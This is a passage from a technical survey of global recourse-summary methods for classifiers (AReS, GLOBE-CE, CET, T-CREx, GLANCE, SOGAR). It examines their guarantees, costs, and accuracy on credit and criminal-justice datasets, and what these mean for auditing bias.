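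Restoring the coverage term doesn't help, because the theorem applies to the whole score, including the constants. U₁ is the number of refused people times the maximum number of rules, here 100 × 20 = 2,000. If no feature costs more than 1 or can move more than two bands, U₃ is 140 and U₄ is 280. With all weights at 1, an empty summary therefore scores 2,420. The best possible summary would cover all 100 people with no failures and no costs, and would score 2,520. The empty summary scores 96% of that, while the theorem guarantees less than 19%. An empty summary always meets the guarantee as long as the weight on coverage is at most about 87 times the weight on incorrectrecourse.

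There is also reason to doubt that the theorem applies. A limit is a matroid if it allows the empty set, allows every subset of any set it allows, and has an exchange property. The exchange property means that whenever the limit allows two sets of different sizes, some rule found only in the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the limit. A cap on the number of rules has this property, but the cap on the number of groups appears not to.

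Suppose a summary may have at most two groups. One allowed set has two rules, one for men and one for women. Another has three rules, all for foreign workers. The second set is larger, so it should contain a rule that can be added to the first, but any of its rules would add a third group. The same happens with AReS's limit of ten groups if one set has ten rules for ten different groups and the other has eleven rules, all for an eleventh group.

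Rawal and Lakkaraju work through the exchange property for the number of rules, then assert that the other limits have it too. Lakkaraju and Caruana make the same assertion for BETA. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing ten or fewer groups herself, because no summary can then exceed the limit on groups and that limit drops out of the calculation. However, an empty summary would still meet the guarantee.

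The search may still work well, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments. Ley and colleagues call the formal guarantees "largely a misdirection of efforts" for a different reason. The guarantees include a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the pool, but that time can still be long when the pool is huge. Ley and colleagues also tried a simpler score without such guarantees, which is recourse accuracy minus a weight times the average cost. In the example, this score would directly count the six extra people rule C helps.

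### Accuracy on three datasets

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS on German Credit and two criminal justice datasets. COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants from Broward County in Florida, labelled as having a high or low risk of reoffending. The bail data covers 18,876 defendants from an unnamed county, with a similar label for crimes committed while on bail. They trained eight classifiers on each dataset and published results for six.

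No other method produced summaries of this kind, so Rawal and Lakkaraju compared AReS with methods that find a separate change for each person. One was Ustun, Spangher and Liu's integer program for linear classifiers. To apply it to other classifiers, Rawal and Lakkaraju first approximated them with linear models, either one around each person or one for each cluster of similar people. The other method, FACE, looks for a change that a person can reach by a feasible path from their present data. The table shows recourse accuracy for AReS in percent, with the best result from the individual methods in brackets.

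| Classifier | COMPAS | German Credit | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.53 (100) | 99.61 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Support vector machine | 99.64 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Neural network, 3 layers | 99.37 (99.40) | 78.23 (50.32) | 96.81 (92.23) |
| Neural network, 5 layers | 98.72 (99.67) | 83.02 (68.31) | 96.18 (92.25) |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 76.17 (60.08) | 58.32 (24.38) | 97.84 (93.03) |
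| Random forest | 72.43 (65.88) | 39.87 (31.32) | 97.11 (92.37) |

The results depend heavily on the classifier. On German Credit, the summary works for 99.61% of the people whom logistic regression refuses and 39.87% of those whom the random forest refuses. Logistic regression is linear, so a given change adds the same amount to everybody's score, and a large enough change works for a whole group. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and the effect of a change depends on the person's other features. This difference probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the summary for the random forest trained on the bail data works for 97.11%.

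The individual methods also do poorly on the same forest, so the difficulty does not come only from making people share rules. Their results also vary widely. With one linear approximation per person, Ustun's method gets 99.40% on the three-layer network for COMPAS but 10.26% on the one for German Credit, and it helps nobody on the five-layer network for German Credit.

An auditor would find 39.87% hard to interpret, because the other 60% may have fixed predictions, or the summary may have missed changes that would help them. Ustun's method found a working change for everyone with the two linear classifiers, so this question doesn't arise there. For the forest, Rawal and Lakkaraju ran no method that could have answered it. One reviewer of the paper asked why they had not compared AReS with an existing method that uses logic solvers and, according to the reviewer, finds the best change for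 any type of model. The revised paper doesn't include that comparison.

Rawal and Lakkaraju trained the classifiers on one half of each dataset, then used the other half both to build the summaries and to test them. The recourse accuracies therefore measure how well the rules fit the people AReS derived them from. Rules that fit a few people may not work for the next applicants. This is a real risk on German Credit, where a model that refuses 30% of 500 applicants leaves 150 people from whom to derive up to 20 rules. It should matter less on the much larger bail dataset. This is acceptable for an auditor who only wants to describe how the classifier treats these 150 people, but a bank that wants to advise new applicants needs to test the rules on people who weren't used to choose them. Ley and colleagues also built and scored their summaries on the same people and left such a test to future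 work.

On all three datasets, recourse accuracy rose as summaries got longer, but stopped rising at about 10 to 15 rules. Rawal and Lakkaraju think people can understand and reason with that many. A reviewer doubted this, citing George Miller's 1956 paper on memory, which puts the limit at about seven items. Miller's limit may not apply directly, because readers can look at the summary instead of memorising it, but comparing 15 rules across several groups is still a lot of work.

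### The dispute over costs

AReS had the lowest mean feature cost in all 18 combinations of dataset and classifier. Part of this advantage may come from averaging only over people for whom the change works. For the random forest on German Credit, AReS's mean of 1.09 is taken over 39.87% of the refused applicants and FACE's mean of 1.35 over 31.32%, and the two groups may not contain the same people.

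That explanation doesn't work for logistic regression on German Credit, where both AReS and Ustun's method help nearly everyone. The mean cost was 1.28 for AReS and 1.69 for Ustun's method. A reviewer called this comparison "misleading and incorrect", since Ustun's method finds the easiest possible change for a linear classifier. The reviewer suspected that Rawal and Lakkaraju had run Ustun's method with settings that were too coarse.

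Rawal and Lakkaraju replied that the settings were fine and that the two methods minimise different things. Ustun's method minimises the shift in percentiles on a logarithmic scale, whereas the table scores both methods by feature costs that AReS was set to keep low. When they used Ustun's cost measure instead, Ustun's method had costs about 8 to 10% lower than AReS.

This comparison is more informative because it shows roughly what people give up by sharing rules. On a measure for which the best individual change is known, the shared changes have a cost about 9 to 11% higher than that best change. An auditor can easily accept this increase in exchange for a short list. But the figure is an average, and a particular applicant may have to do much more than her easiest change requires. The revised paper omits this comparison but still reports the original costs.

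Another reviewer objected to the randomly generated feature costs. Rawal and Lakkaraju replied that they had also surveyed people about the features in German Credit, and that using those answers did not significantly change recourse accuracy or mean cost. The revised paper describes only the simulated comparisons.

The same reviewer asked whether rules might contradict each other. Rawal and Lakkaraju conceded that the rules could, but reported that this happened in fewer than 0.2% of cases.

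### Claims that went too far

Several reviewers thought the paper claimed too much. The submitted version stated that AReS consistently found the most accurate and lowest-cost changes for every dataset and model, which its own results contradicted. The revised version states that in the main experiments AReS always had the lowest cost and was either the most accurate method or within half a percentage point of it. This is correct for those experiments, but in the appendix AReS is almost one percentage point less accurate than the best method on the five-layer network for COMPAS.

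One reviewer also objected to a theorem that presents earlier methods for individuals as special cases of AReS. A single rule that describes one person completely is a counterfactual explanation, and if the pool of targets contains every possible combination of feature values, AReS searches for the same change as Wachter and colleagues' method. The reviewer saw nothing new in this beyond a general way of writing such problems, and Rawal and Lakkaraju agreed that they had included the theorem only to show the connection. Using AReS this way to advise people would also be impractical, because even twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations.

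The conference's reviewers leaned towards accepting the paper, and the decision included requests to highlight its limitations and tone down phrases such as "first ever". In their revised conclusion, Rawal and Lakkaraju still call AReS "the first ever framework" of its kind. The revised paper has no separate section on limitations, which one reviewer had made a condition for acceptance, but its section on broader impact discusses some of them. They warn there that the approximate search and badly chosen weights can each hide a real bias or suggest one that does not exist, and that small groups are especially at risk. They advise auditors to run AReS several times with different weights and candidate conditions, and to investigate any apparent unfairness before acting on it.

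Repeated runs are practical only if each one is reasonably fast. A reviewer asked for an analysis of the computing effort compared with the other methods, but the revised paper doesn't include one.

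## From fixed rules to a shared direction: the J.P. Morgan reimplementation and GLOBE-CE

In 2022, Ley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan rebuilt AReS and also wrote a faster version. They tested both on two neural networks, one trained on German Credit and one on HELOC, a dataset of almost 10,000 applications for credit secured on the applicant's home. The standard version needed 45 minutes on German Credit and over 18 hours on HELOC to match the accuracy that the faster version reached within five minutes. An auditor who followed Rawal and Lakkaraju's advice and repeated the standard HELOC run with five different settings would wait about four days.

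### Why the original search is slow

Because each AReS rule combines three conditions from a single list, the number of combinations grows with the cube of the list's length. A list of 100 conditions gives a million combinations, and a list of 200 gives eight million. The program must check each one to find the valid rules, then run the classifier to find whom each valid rule would help. Finally, it searches the whole pool for a good set of rules, which takes the longest. The work also grows with the number of refused people. The HELOC network refused 3,882 people and the German Credit network only 162, so testing a change on everyone refused takes 24 times as many decisions for HELOC.

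Numerical features make the problem worse, and all 23 features in HELOC are numerical. Ley and colleagues divided each into ten bands. Wide bands lead to unrealistic advice, because a rule can only move people from one band to another. If an income band spans $20,000, no rule can recommend a rise of $500. Narrow bands produce so many conditions that apriori takes too long.

Narrow bands also contain fewer people, so many fall below the support threshold. In the full runs of the original method on HELOC, a condition had to hold for about 32% of people to get onto the list, so at most three bands of any one feature could qualify. If only one band qualifies, no rule can change that feature, because a rule needs one band to start from and another to end in.

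These thresholds are far higher than the 1% that Rawal and Lakkaraju reported. Even on German Credit, the full runs of the rebuilt original used thresholds of 30.5% or more. It is unclear how Rawal and Lakkaraju managed with 1%, but they may have had a more efficient program or given it fewer conditions to combine. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that their own version is far from the most efficient possible, so the 18 hours may be due as much to their program as to AReS, though a better program would still face the cubic growth.

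### Three shortcuts

The faster version saves time when it builds the pool, when it tests the rules and when it searches for the final set.

When building the pool, the program considers a condition as a situation or a target only if a rule could change it into another condition or the reverse. For example, if "foreign worker = yes and sex = male" is the only condition on the list that combines those two features, no rule can change it into anything else, so it can serve only as a heading. If 50 of 100 conditions remain as possible situations and targets, the program checks 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 combinations instead of a million and produces the same pool.

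Ley and colleagues also tried another way of building the pool, which works much better for numerical features. For each group and situation, the program runs apriori again to look for targets among the people who are not in that situation. It accepts a target even if only one person in the data meets it, so many more changes get into the pool. But this also means that one unusual applicant is enough to make a target look attainable.

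The second way to save time is to test only part of the pool. The program took 40 seconds to build the pool of 119,708 German Credit rules and another 300 seconds to test them all. Together, the rules worked for 84% of the refused applicants. But the program had already reached 84% after five seconds of testing, which at an even pace is about 2,000 rules. The other 117,000 or so only offered more ways to help the same people. Raising the threshold to get an equally small pool produced rules that helped only 27%. A stricter variant keeps a rule only if it helps somebody whom no earlier rule helps.

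Before the final search, the program can also sort the remaining rules by recourse accuracy and keep only the highest-ranked. This could discard a rule that would help ten difficult cases if the top rules all help the same easy ones. On these two datasets, searching the smaller pools reduced accuracy only slightly.

The speed comparison also measures only how quickly each version finds changes that work, however hard those changes are. Ley and colleagues set the weights on both cost measures to zero, because AReS had difficulty reaching sufficient accuracy in a reasonable time and the average costs were low anyway.

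Later papers call the improved program Fast AReS. Ley and colleagues published its code, and Kavouras and colleagues used it to compare AReS with their own method. Results for "AReS" in later papers may therefore come from the J.P. Morgan program instead of Rawal and Lakkaraju's.

### How a poor summary misleads about bias

Fast AReS still requires everyone who follows a rule to make the same change. Suppose three refused applicants need to raise their income by 1, 2 and 6 bands to get approved, and each band counts as one unit of effort.

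| Change | Works for | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 2 bands | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| Everyone moves 6 bands | 3 of 3 | 6 |
| Each person moves as far as necessary | 3 of 3 | 3 |

A shift of 2 is too small to change the third applicant's decision, and a shift of 6 is six times what the first applicant needs. Separate AReS rules for different situations can reduce this excess, but only if those situations happen to separate people who are close to approval from people who are far from it.

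The waste matters to an auditor mainly because it distorts comparisons between groups. Ley and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on GLOBE-CE, describe two ways the false or hidden biases mentioned in the first section can arise. The changes may be harder than necessary, or they may work for too few people.

A search that returns changes with unnecessary cost can make a classifier look biased when it isn't. Suppose men and women could both get approved by raising their income by three bands. If the search finds this change for men but finds only a six-band rise in savings for women, women seem to face twice the cost, even though the classifier treats both groups alike. The same mistake can also hide a bias. If women need a six-band change and men need only a three-band one, a search that misses the men's easier change and settles for a six-band one will make the groups look equal.

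Low recourse accuracy causes similar errors because the average cost leaves out everyone for whom the summary fails. Suppose three men need to move 1, 2 and 6 bands, and three women need to move 1, 2 and 12. A shift of 2 works for two people in each group at a cost of 2, so the summary shows no difference between the groups, even though the remaining woman has to move twice as far as the remaining man.

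Poor accuracy can also suggest a bias where there is none. Suppose the men need shifts of 1, 2 and 6 bands, and so do the women. If the summary gives all the men a shift of 2 and all the women a shift of 6, the average costs are 2 and 6. An auditor who also checked the accuracy would see that the summary works for 67% of the men and 100% of the women, and would know not to compare the costs directly.

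### One direction, a different size for each person

GLOBE-CE, short for Global & Efficient Counterfactual Explanations, gives each group a shared direction of change and fits the size of the change to each person. The altered data are

x' = x + kδ

Here x is the person's actual data, δ is the direction that the whole group shares, and k is the multiple of δ that the person needs. If δ is "$1,000 more income and $500 less debt", an applicant with k = 3 needs $3,000 more income and $1,500 less debt, and one with k = 10 needs $10,000 more income and $5,000 less debt. For the three applicants in the table, δ is one band of income and k is 1, 2 and 6, so the average cost is 3.

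To find a direction, the program draws many at random, scales them to the same cost and keeps the one that gets the most people approved. It then tries changes of different sizes in that direction and records the smallest that works for each person. It doesn't build a pool of triples, so it avoids the cubic growth. It also needs bands for numerical features only to measure cost. Crossing one of ten equal bands costs 1, crossing half a band costs 0.5, and changing a category costs 1.

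Ley and colleagues point out that a single direction is best for everyone only if the boundary between refusal and approval is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. A given change then adds the same amount to everyone's score, so the best feature for the whole group to change is the one that adds the most for the effort required, provided that everyone can change it far enough. The boundary of a neural network or a set of decision trees can bend, so the easiest direction may differ from person to person.

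Random draws also don't guarantee that the chosen direction is the easiest one for a group, so GLOBE-CE is open to the same objection about bias as AReS. If the draws miss an easy direction for women, the audit will overstate how hard it is for women to get a different decision. An auditor can guard against this by drawing more directions and checking whether the gap between groups remains, which is practical because each run is short.

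### Turning a direction into rules

Adding a fraction to a category makes no sense, unlike adding a fraction of a band to someone's income. Classifiers usually store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, a format called one-hot encoding. If the housing options are renting, owning and living rent-free, a renter is (1, 0, 0), an owner is (0, 1, 0) and someone living rent-free is (0, 0, 1).

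Suppose the housing part of δ is (0.2, 0.9, 0.1). With k = 1, a renter becomes (1.2, 0.9, 0.1). This is not a valid category, so GLOBE-CE picks the option with the largest number, and the applicant is still a renter. With k = 1.5, the result is (1.3, 1.35, 0.15). The second number is now the largest, so she becomes an owner.

Ley and colleagues prove that any such shift amounts to a set of if-then rules, and they work out the size at which each rule switches on. A person in category i moves to the category with the largest entry in δ once

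k > 1 / (δ_max − δᵢ)

Here δ_max is the largest entry and δᵢ is the entry for the person's present category. The present category starts ahead by 1, and the category with the largest entry gains δ_max − δᵢ on it for every unit of k, so it overtakes when k times that difference exceeds 1. In the example, people who live rent-free become owners when k exceeds 1/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1.25, and renters do when k exceeds 1/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 1.43. Owners never move, because their category starts ahead and also gains the most.

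All the rules for one feature therefore have the same target. A direction can move both renters and people who live rent-free into ownership, but it cannot also move owners into renting. AReS does not have this restriction because each of its triples has its own target.

### Reading the cumulative rules chart

Ley and colleagues present these rules in a cumulative rules chart. Each row adds the rules that take effect at a larger size and gives the share of refused people who would be approved at that size or a smaller one. Suppose δ also has the entries 0 for having no guarantor and 0.5 for having one. People without a guarantor then have to find one when k exceeds 1/(0.5 − 0) = 2. The chart might look like this, with invented approval figures.

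| Size k | Rule added | Approved so far |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.25 | Lives rent-free → owns a home | 10% |
| Above 1.43 | Rents → owns a home | 55% |
| Above 2 | No guarantor → a guarantor | 90% |

Anyone who needs the third row must also follow the earlier rules that apply to her. A homeowner without a guarantor only has to find one, at a cost of 1. A renter without a guarantor has to buy a home and find a guarantor, at a cost of 2. Perhaps a guarantor alone would have been enough for her, but a renter never gets that option with this direction because the housing rule always takes effect first.

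An auditor can see from such a chart which changes matter early and how much each further rule adds. She can also compare the charts for two groups. If one group reaches 90% after two rules and another only after five, that may indicate recourse bias, although the direction found for one group may also just be better than the other's. The 10% of people left without approval in the example may have fixed predictions, or may need a change that this direction does not include.

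### The comparison with AReS

Kavouras and colleagues ran Fast AReS and GLOBE-CE on a neural network trained on HELOC. Fast AReS, limited to four changes, worked for 12% of the people the network refused. GLOBE-CE, with no limit on the number of sizes, worked for 84%. They also timed both methods on five datasets, limiting each method to four changes. GLOBE-CE took at most about 30 seconds, while Fast AReS usually took between 150 and 400.

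Fast AReS helped 12% of refused people on this network, so a comparison of costs between groups would rest on only that share, and the earlier warning about low accuracy applies in full. The average cost was 1.03 for Fast AReS and 2.63 for GLOBE-CE, but the lower figure leaves out the 88% whom Fast AReS failed to help, who probably included most of the people furthest from approval.

Furman and colleagues also found that GLOBE-CE works for more people than AReS, and they attribute the difference to AReS's fixed changes. On HELOC, where every feature is numeric, a rule that moves people by whole bands will often move them too far or not far enough.

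However, the 12% and 84% results were obtained under different limits. Fast AReS was limited to four fixed changes, while GLOBE-CE could use a different size of change for each person. Some of GLOBE-CE's advantage in accuracy therefore comes from being less of a summary than AReS.

### What the group no longer shares

Everyone who follows an AReS rule gets the same instruction, whereas members of a GLOBE-CE group share only the features to change and the proportions between them. The size of the change can vary. Kavouras and colleagues object that this can produce a large number of "micro-actions", one for each size used. They counted an average of 225 different changes per run for the neural network trained on the HELOC data, and 513 for logistic regression on the same data.

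Those counts can overstate a summary's complexity. When Kavouras and colleagues limited GLOBE-CE to four sizes of change, it still worked for 99.9% of the people whom logistic regression refused, and the average cost rose from 0.44 to 0.6. An auditor could have replaced 513 changes with four and lost little. On the neural network, however, the same limit cut recourse accuracy from 84% to less than half, and the results varied greatly between splits of the data.

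The shape of the boundary probably explains much of this difference. With a linear classifier, a person approved at one size of change is also approved at any larger size, so a few well-spaced sizes suit almost everyone. With a neural network, a larger change can move someone all the way through the approval region and out of it, so a size that one person needs may fail for another who needed less.

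Kavouras and colleagues also object that a direction has no clear endpoint, so people cannot learn from it how much they must change. A refused applicant can do little with "Raise your income and reduce your debt in a ratio of two to one" unless she also has an amount. A bank could run the classifier on her data and put her own figures in the letter, which would help her more than a fixed rule that requires too large a change. But the letter would then be an individual explanation, and she could not have worked out the figures from the published summary.

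The direction alone can mislead an auditor, because two groups may share a direction even though one has to go twice as far along it. She therefore also needs the distribution of sizes or costs. Checking a summary takes more work too. She can test an AReS rule by applying one change to everyone who matches it and counting the approvals, but to test a direction she first has to find the right size of change for each person.

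Fixed proportions can also force people to make changes they don't need. Of the ten applicants in the first section, five needed to cut their debt by $4,000 and five needed to raise their income by $6,000. The average change, $3,000 more income and $2,000 less debt, worked for none of them. As a direction it works for all ten, because doubling it brings everyone within the limits. But the first five would then also have to earn $6,000 more, and the other five would also have to pay off $4,000 of debt, though neither group needed the extra change.

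Some of this waste is unavoidable with a single direction, because any direction that helps all ten applicants has to include both income and debt. Ley and colleagues offer a variant, dGLOBE-CE, that finds several directions. With one direction for income and another for debt, each applicant could change only what she needs to. But the auditor would know which applicants need which direction only if the summary also described the two groups.

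## Methods that divide people into groups: CET, T-CREx, GLANCE and SOGAR

AReS describes its groups, but they can overlap and leave people out. In the earlier example, ten of the 100 refused applicants matched two rules and ten matched none. A decision tree avoids both problems because it sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, so each person ends up in exactly one final group, called a leaf. *Counterfactual Explanation Trees* (CET), by Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2022), builds summaries from such trees by giving each leaf one change.

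### One change for each leaf

For the ten applicants in the first section, a tree needs only one split, at a debt of $5,000. The five applicants with debt above that amount cut it by $4,000, and the other five raise their income by $6,000. All ten get approved, and nobody makes an unnecessary change. An auditor can also see from the split who needs which change, information that two GLOBE-CE directions alone would not provide.

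Kanamori and colleagues name two advantages of this format. The questions that lead to a leaf show why a person receives a particular change, and these reasons cannot conflict because each person reaches only one leaf. But a refused person has less choice. The unmarried woman who matched two AReS rules could have looked at both, whereas a tree would give her only one change.

Everyone in a leaf still gets the same change, as under an AReS rule, even if a smaller change would be enough for some of them. The tree can separate these people from those who need the full change only by splitting the leaf again with another question.

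*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) cites two propositions from the CET paper that bear on how many leaves a tree needs. According to one, a single change for everybody can be arbitrarily costly if some people are far from approval. Suppose nine applicants each need $1,000 more income and the tenth needs $20,000. A single raise that works for all ten comes to $200,000 in total, and every further dollar the tenth applicant needs adds ten dollars to that total. Giving the tenth applicant a separate leaf reduces the total to $29,000.

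The other proposition is that splitting a leaf into more groups never makes the results worse. If both halves keep the old change, the cost and the number of failures stay the same, and either half can then switch to a better change if there is one. Repeated splitting would eventually give each person a separate leaf, so a useful method has to limit the number of groups and find good ones within that limit.

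CET looks for a tree with a low value of

cost + γ × recourse loss

where γ sets how heavily a failure counts. It uses stochastic local search, which tries random alterations to the tree and works out new changes for the altered groups. A software library discussed at the end of this section includes a version of the method, and its documentation page, *CET*, gives defaults of 1,000 rounds of search and at most three questions in a row, which allows eight leaves.

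Such a search can miss the best tree, and a second run may return a different one. The analyst also has to choose γ beforehand. If the summary fails for too many people, she has to raise γ and run the search again. In tests by Chatzis and colleagues, a run took 2.5 to 7.5 minutes on three smaller datasets and more than an hour on the largest.

### Regions where the classifier approves

T-CREx, which Bewley and colleagues developed at J.P. Morgan, also uses trees, but it starts from the people the classifier approves. It finds regions of the data where approval is common, then assigns each refused person a region to aim for.

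To find the regions, T-CREx trains an ordinary decision tree to imitate the classifier. Each question in this surrogate tree divides the data further, so every leaf and every branching point corresponds to a box such as "income above $30,000 and debt at most $5,000". A box is a valid rule if it contains enough people (2% of the data in the main experiments) and the classifier approves a large enough share of them (90% or 99%). T-CREx drops any valid box that lies inside a larger valid one. In the paper's example, a tree with 37 leaves gives 73 boxes, of which four remain.

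The edges of these boxes, extended in every direction, cut the data into a grid. All the people in one cell of the grid have to change the same features to get into a given box. T-CREx defines the cost of a box as

number of features to change − share of people already in the box

The share is at most 1, so it matters mainly for choosing between boxes that require the same number of changes. Everyone in a cell therefore has the same best box, and the program needs to find it for only one point per cell. A second decision tree then merges cells that have the same best box into larger regions, which Bewley and colleagues call metarules. In the illustration, 15 cells become seven metarules. A metarule describes who should follow a rule, as q and c do in an AReS triple.

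This cost ignores how much a feature has to change. Raising an income from $20,000 to $100,000 counts as one change, while earning $500 more and owing $100 less counts as two. Bewley and colleagues left distance out on purpose, because if it counted, the best box could differ between two people with almost the same data, and no metarule could guarantee one best rule for everyone it covers. When they measured the distance from each person to the nearest point of the assigned box, T-CREx required smaller changes than AReS on seven of nine datasets.

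One of their summaries, for a classifier that predicts high or low income from the Adult census data, has two rules and five metarules. An unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week would have to be married and hold at least a bachelor's degree, while staying between 40 and 51 years old and working no more than 40 hours. At 55, the same person would also have to work at least 41 hours. Unlike a flipset, the rule includes what has to stay the same. This matters here because a 49-year-old who starts a four-year degree will be over 51 when she graduates.

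T-CREx has no setting that rules out impossible changes. On a diabetes dataset, one rule for a "no diabetes" prediction requires a glucose level of at most 139.5 and an age of at most 30.5. T-CREx assigned this rule to 12 of 23 test patients. Six of them already had low enough glucose, so the only change the rule required was a lower age. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think they could add such restrictions without major changes to the method.

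T-CREx's "accuracy" is the share of people already inside a box whom the classifier approves, not the share of refused people who would be approved if they moved there. Suppose a box contains everyone with an income of at least $30,000, and the classifier approves 90 of the 100 people in it, refusing only the ten who earn between $30,000 and $32,000. The box has an accuracy of 90%, but if every refused applicant outside it raised their income just enough to enter, all of them would be refused again.

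T-CREx with the 99% threshold had the highest accuracy in this sense on eight of the nine datasets, and AReS was narrowly ahead on the ninth. This shows that T-CREx finds regions where approval is common. But a refused person also needs to know how far into the region she has to go, which the rule doesn't specify.

### Clusters that merge

GLANCE, the method of Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, first groups refused people with similar data into clusters. As Chatzis and colleagues describe it, the program proposes several changes for each cluster, then merges clusters whose members resemble each other or need similar changes. It then picks one change for each remaining cluster, giving priority to getting as many people approved as possible.

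GLANCE could start by splitting the ten applicants into two clusters, those with too much debt and those with too little income, and give each cluster its own easy change. If the analyst allowed only one group, GLANCE would have to merge the clusters, and all ten applicants would have to make both changes.

*Unifying Perspectives* (2024) criticizes methods that group people and find changes in separate steps as inefficient and heavily dependent on the clustering algorithm and its settings. This dependence matters to auditors because people with similar data do not always have similar routes to approval. If a different number of starting clusters led to different final groups, a gap between two groups might be due to the settings and not the classifier. Clustering also doesn't by itself produce a condition such as "debt above $5,000", so someone has to describe each group before an auditor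 can interpret its change.

### All the best trade-offs at once

Chatzis and colleagues at the National Technical University of Athens published SOGAR (Summaries of Optimal and Global Actionable Recourse) in May 2026. It keeps CET's format, a small tree with one change per leaf, but replaces the random search with an exact one. The analyst doesn't have to choose γ, because SOGAR returns every summary that offers a worthwhile trade-off between how much effort the changes take and how often they fail.

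Suppose there are only four possible summaries for 100 refused people.

| Summary | Average cost | Recourse loss |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.09 | 30% |
| X | 0.14 | 15% |
| Y | 0.20 | 20% |
| Z | 0.25 | 5% |

X is better than Y because it requires less effort and fails for fewer people. The choice between W, X and Z depends on how much extra effort it is acceptable to ask of people to prevent a failure. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats in one respect without being worse in the other.

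CET would return only one of them. With γ = 1, it would return X, which has the lowest score at 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29. With γ = 2, it would return Z. CET would never return some good summaries, whatever the value of γ. If Y failed for 12% of people instead of 20%, it would belong on the front, since no other summary would be better in both respects. But it would score better than X only if γ were above 2, and better than Z only if γ were below about 0.71, and no value of γ satisfies both conditions.

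SOGAR begins with a list of possible changes, each made of up to three edits. An edit flips a yes-or-no feature, switches a category, or moves a numeric feature up or down by one or more bins. The list had more than 120,000 changes for a dataset on employees and more than 90,000 for German Credit. Chatzis and colleagues ruled out changes to features such as sex, race and age, and let others change in only one direction, so that no summary includes lowering a person's income.

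SOGAR measures cost as the largest percentile shift in any feature, as Ustun and colleagues recommended for audits. Moving income, savings and debt by ten percentiles each therefore costs 0.10, the same as moving income alone. SOGAR can change three features at little extra cost, and its results depend on doing so. When Chatzis and colleagues allowed only two edits, recourse loss on the Adult data rose from 17% to 44% for one classifier, and on the employee data from 7% to 17%.

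This measure also makes rare yes-or-no features seem easier to get than common ones. Suppose 5% of applicants have a guarantor, and the data record "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Then 95% of people are at 0 or below and 100% are at 1 or below, so finding a guarantor has a cost of 0.05. If 90% of applicants had one, the cost would be 0.90. Raising an amount that is zero for nearly everybody also has a low cost. This may explain some of SOGAR's lowest average costs, but Chatzis and colleagues don't list the changes behind them.

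### How the exact search works

SOGAR first applies every change on the list to every refused person and stores the cost and the classifier's decision. The Adult dataset has over 100,000 changes and about 19,000 refused people, which gives roughly two billion results. The search can then look up these results instead of running the classifier again.

The search uses dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and combines their solutions to solve larger ones. Suppose a question divides the 100 refused people into two groups of 50, each with two changes worth considering.

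| Half | Change | Total cost | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 5 | 20 |
| First | B | 10 | 5 |
| Second | C | 4 | 10 |
| Second | D | 15 | 0 |

There are four ways to combine them. A with C gives summary W from the earlier table, with a total cost of 9 and 30 failures. B with C gives X, A with D gives Y, and B with D gives Z. SOGAR discards Y because another summary beats it. It then does the same for every other possible question, pools the results and again discards every summary that another one beats. For a deeper tree, each half can have further questions, and SOGAR combines the best small trees for the two halves in the same way.

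It can discard options at every stage because costs and failures add up across groups. If one change for the first half has a lower cost than another and fails for fewer people, any tree that uses the worse change improves when the better one replaces it. Chatzis and colleagues prove that their problem has this property, so they can use STreeD, an existing solver for decision trees, and are guaranteed to find the complete Pareto front.

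This guarantee is much stronger than the one for AReS, which an empty summary can meet. But it covers only trees of the chosen depth, with the chosen bins and list of changes. In the experiments, each leaf also had to contain at least 50 refused people, or 500 for Adult. If a classifier refuses 30% of the applicants in German Credit, it refuses about 270 of the 900 people used to build each tree, so no tree can have more than five leaves. A minority with fewer than 50 refused applicants cannot have its own leaf.

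SOGAR found about 6,000 summaries for Adult, more than anyone is likely to read. An auditor can use them to check whether a gap between groups persists along the whole front, as Chatzis and colleagues did for women and men. A bank that wants to advise applicants still has to pick one summary, and that choice determines how many applicants will follow the advice and still be rejected.

### SOGAR's benchmark

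Chatzis and colleagues compared SOGAR with five other methods on four datasets. Only German Credit is about loans. Attrition covers about 1,400 employees, Bank Marketing about 4,500 bank customers and Adult about 50,000 people. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and two ensembles of decision trees, built with XGBoost and LightGBM. The table shows the average cost followed by the recourse loss, averaged over ten splits of the data. A dash means the method ran for more than an hour.

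| Data and classifier | SOGAR | GLANCE | GLOBE-CE | CET | AReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition, neural network | 0.05, <1% | 0.54, <1% | 0.81, <1% | 0.30, 10% | 0.23, 23% |
| Attrition, XGBoost | 0.23, 2% | 0.56, 2% | 0.75, 0% | 0.40, 17% | 0.02, 97% |
| Attrition, LightGBM | 0.30, 7% | 0.62, 8% | 0.79, 1% | 0.26, 58% | 0.44, 44% |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.02, 0% | 0.47, <1% | 0.91, 1% | 0.04, 44% | 0.17, 39% |
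| German Credit, XGBoost | 0.09, 2% | 0.50, <1% | 0.92, 25% | 0.12, 25% | 0.41, 13% |
| German Credit, LightGBM | 0.11, 3% | 0.52, <1% | 0.91, 23% | 0.13, 31% | 0.19, 65% |
| Bank, neural network | 0.17, 29% | 0.65, <1% | 0.87, 4% | 0.27, 60% | – |
| Bank, XGBoost | 0.21, 26% | 0.69, 3% | 0.91, 1% | 0.51, 24% | – |
| Bank, LightGBM | 0.19, 6% | 0.71, <1% | 0.92, <1% | 0.60, 1% | 0.36, 80% |
| Adult, neural network | 0.03, 3% | 0.96, 0% | 0.98, 0% | – | – |
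| Adult, XGBoost | 0.30, 34% | 0.96, <1% | 0.98, 0% | – | – |
| Adult, LightGBM | 0.35, 17% | 0.93, <1% | 0.97, 0% | – | – |

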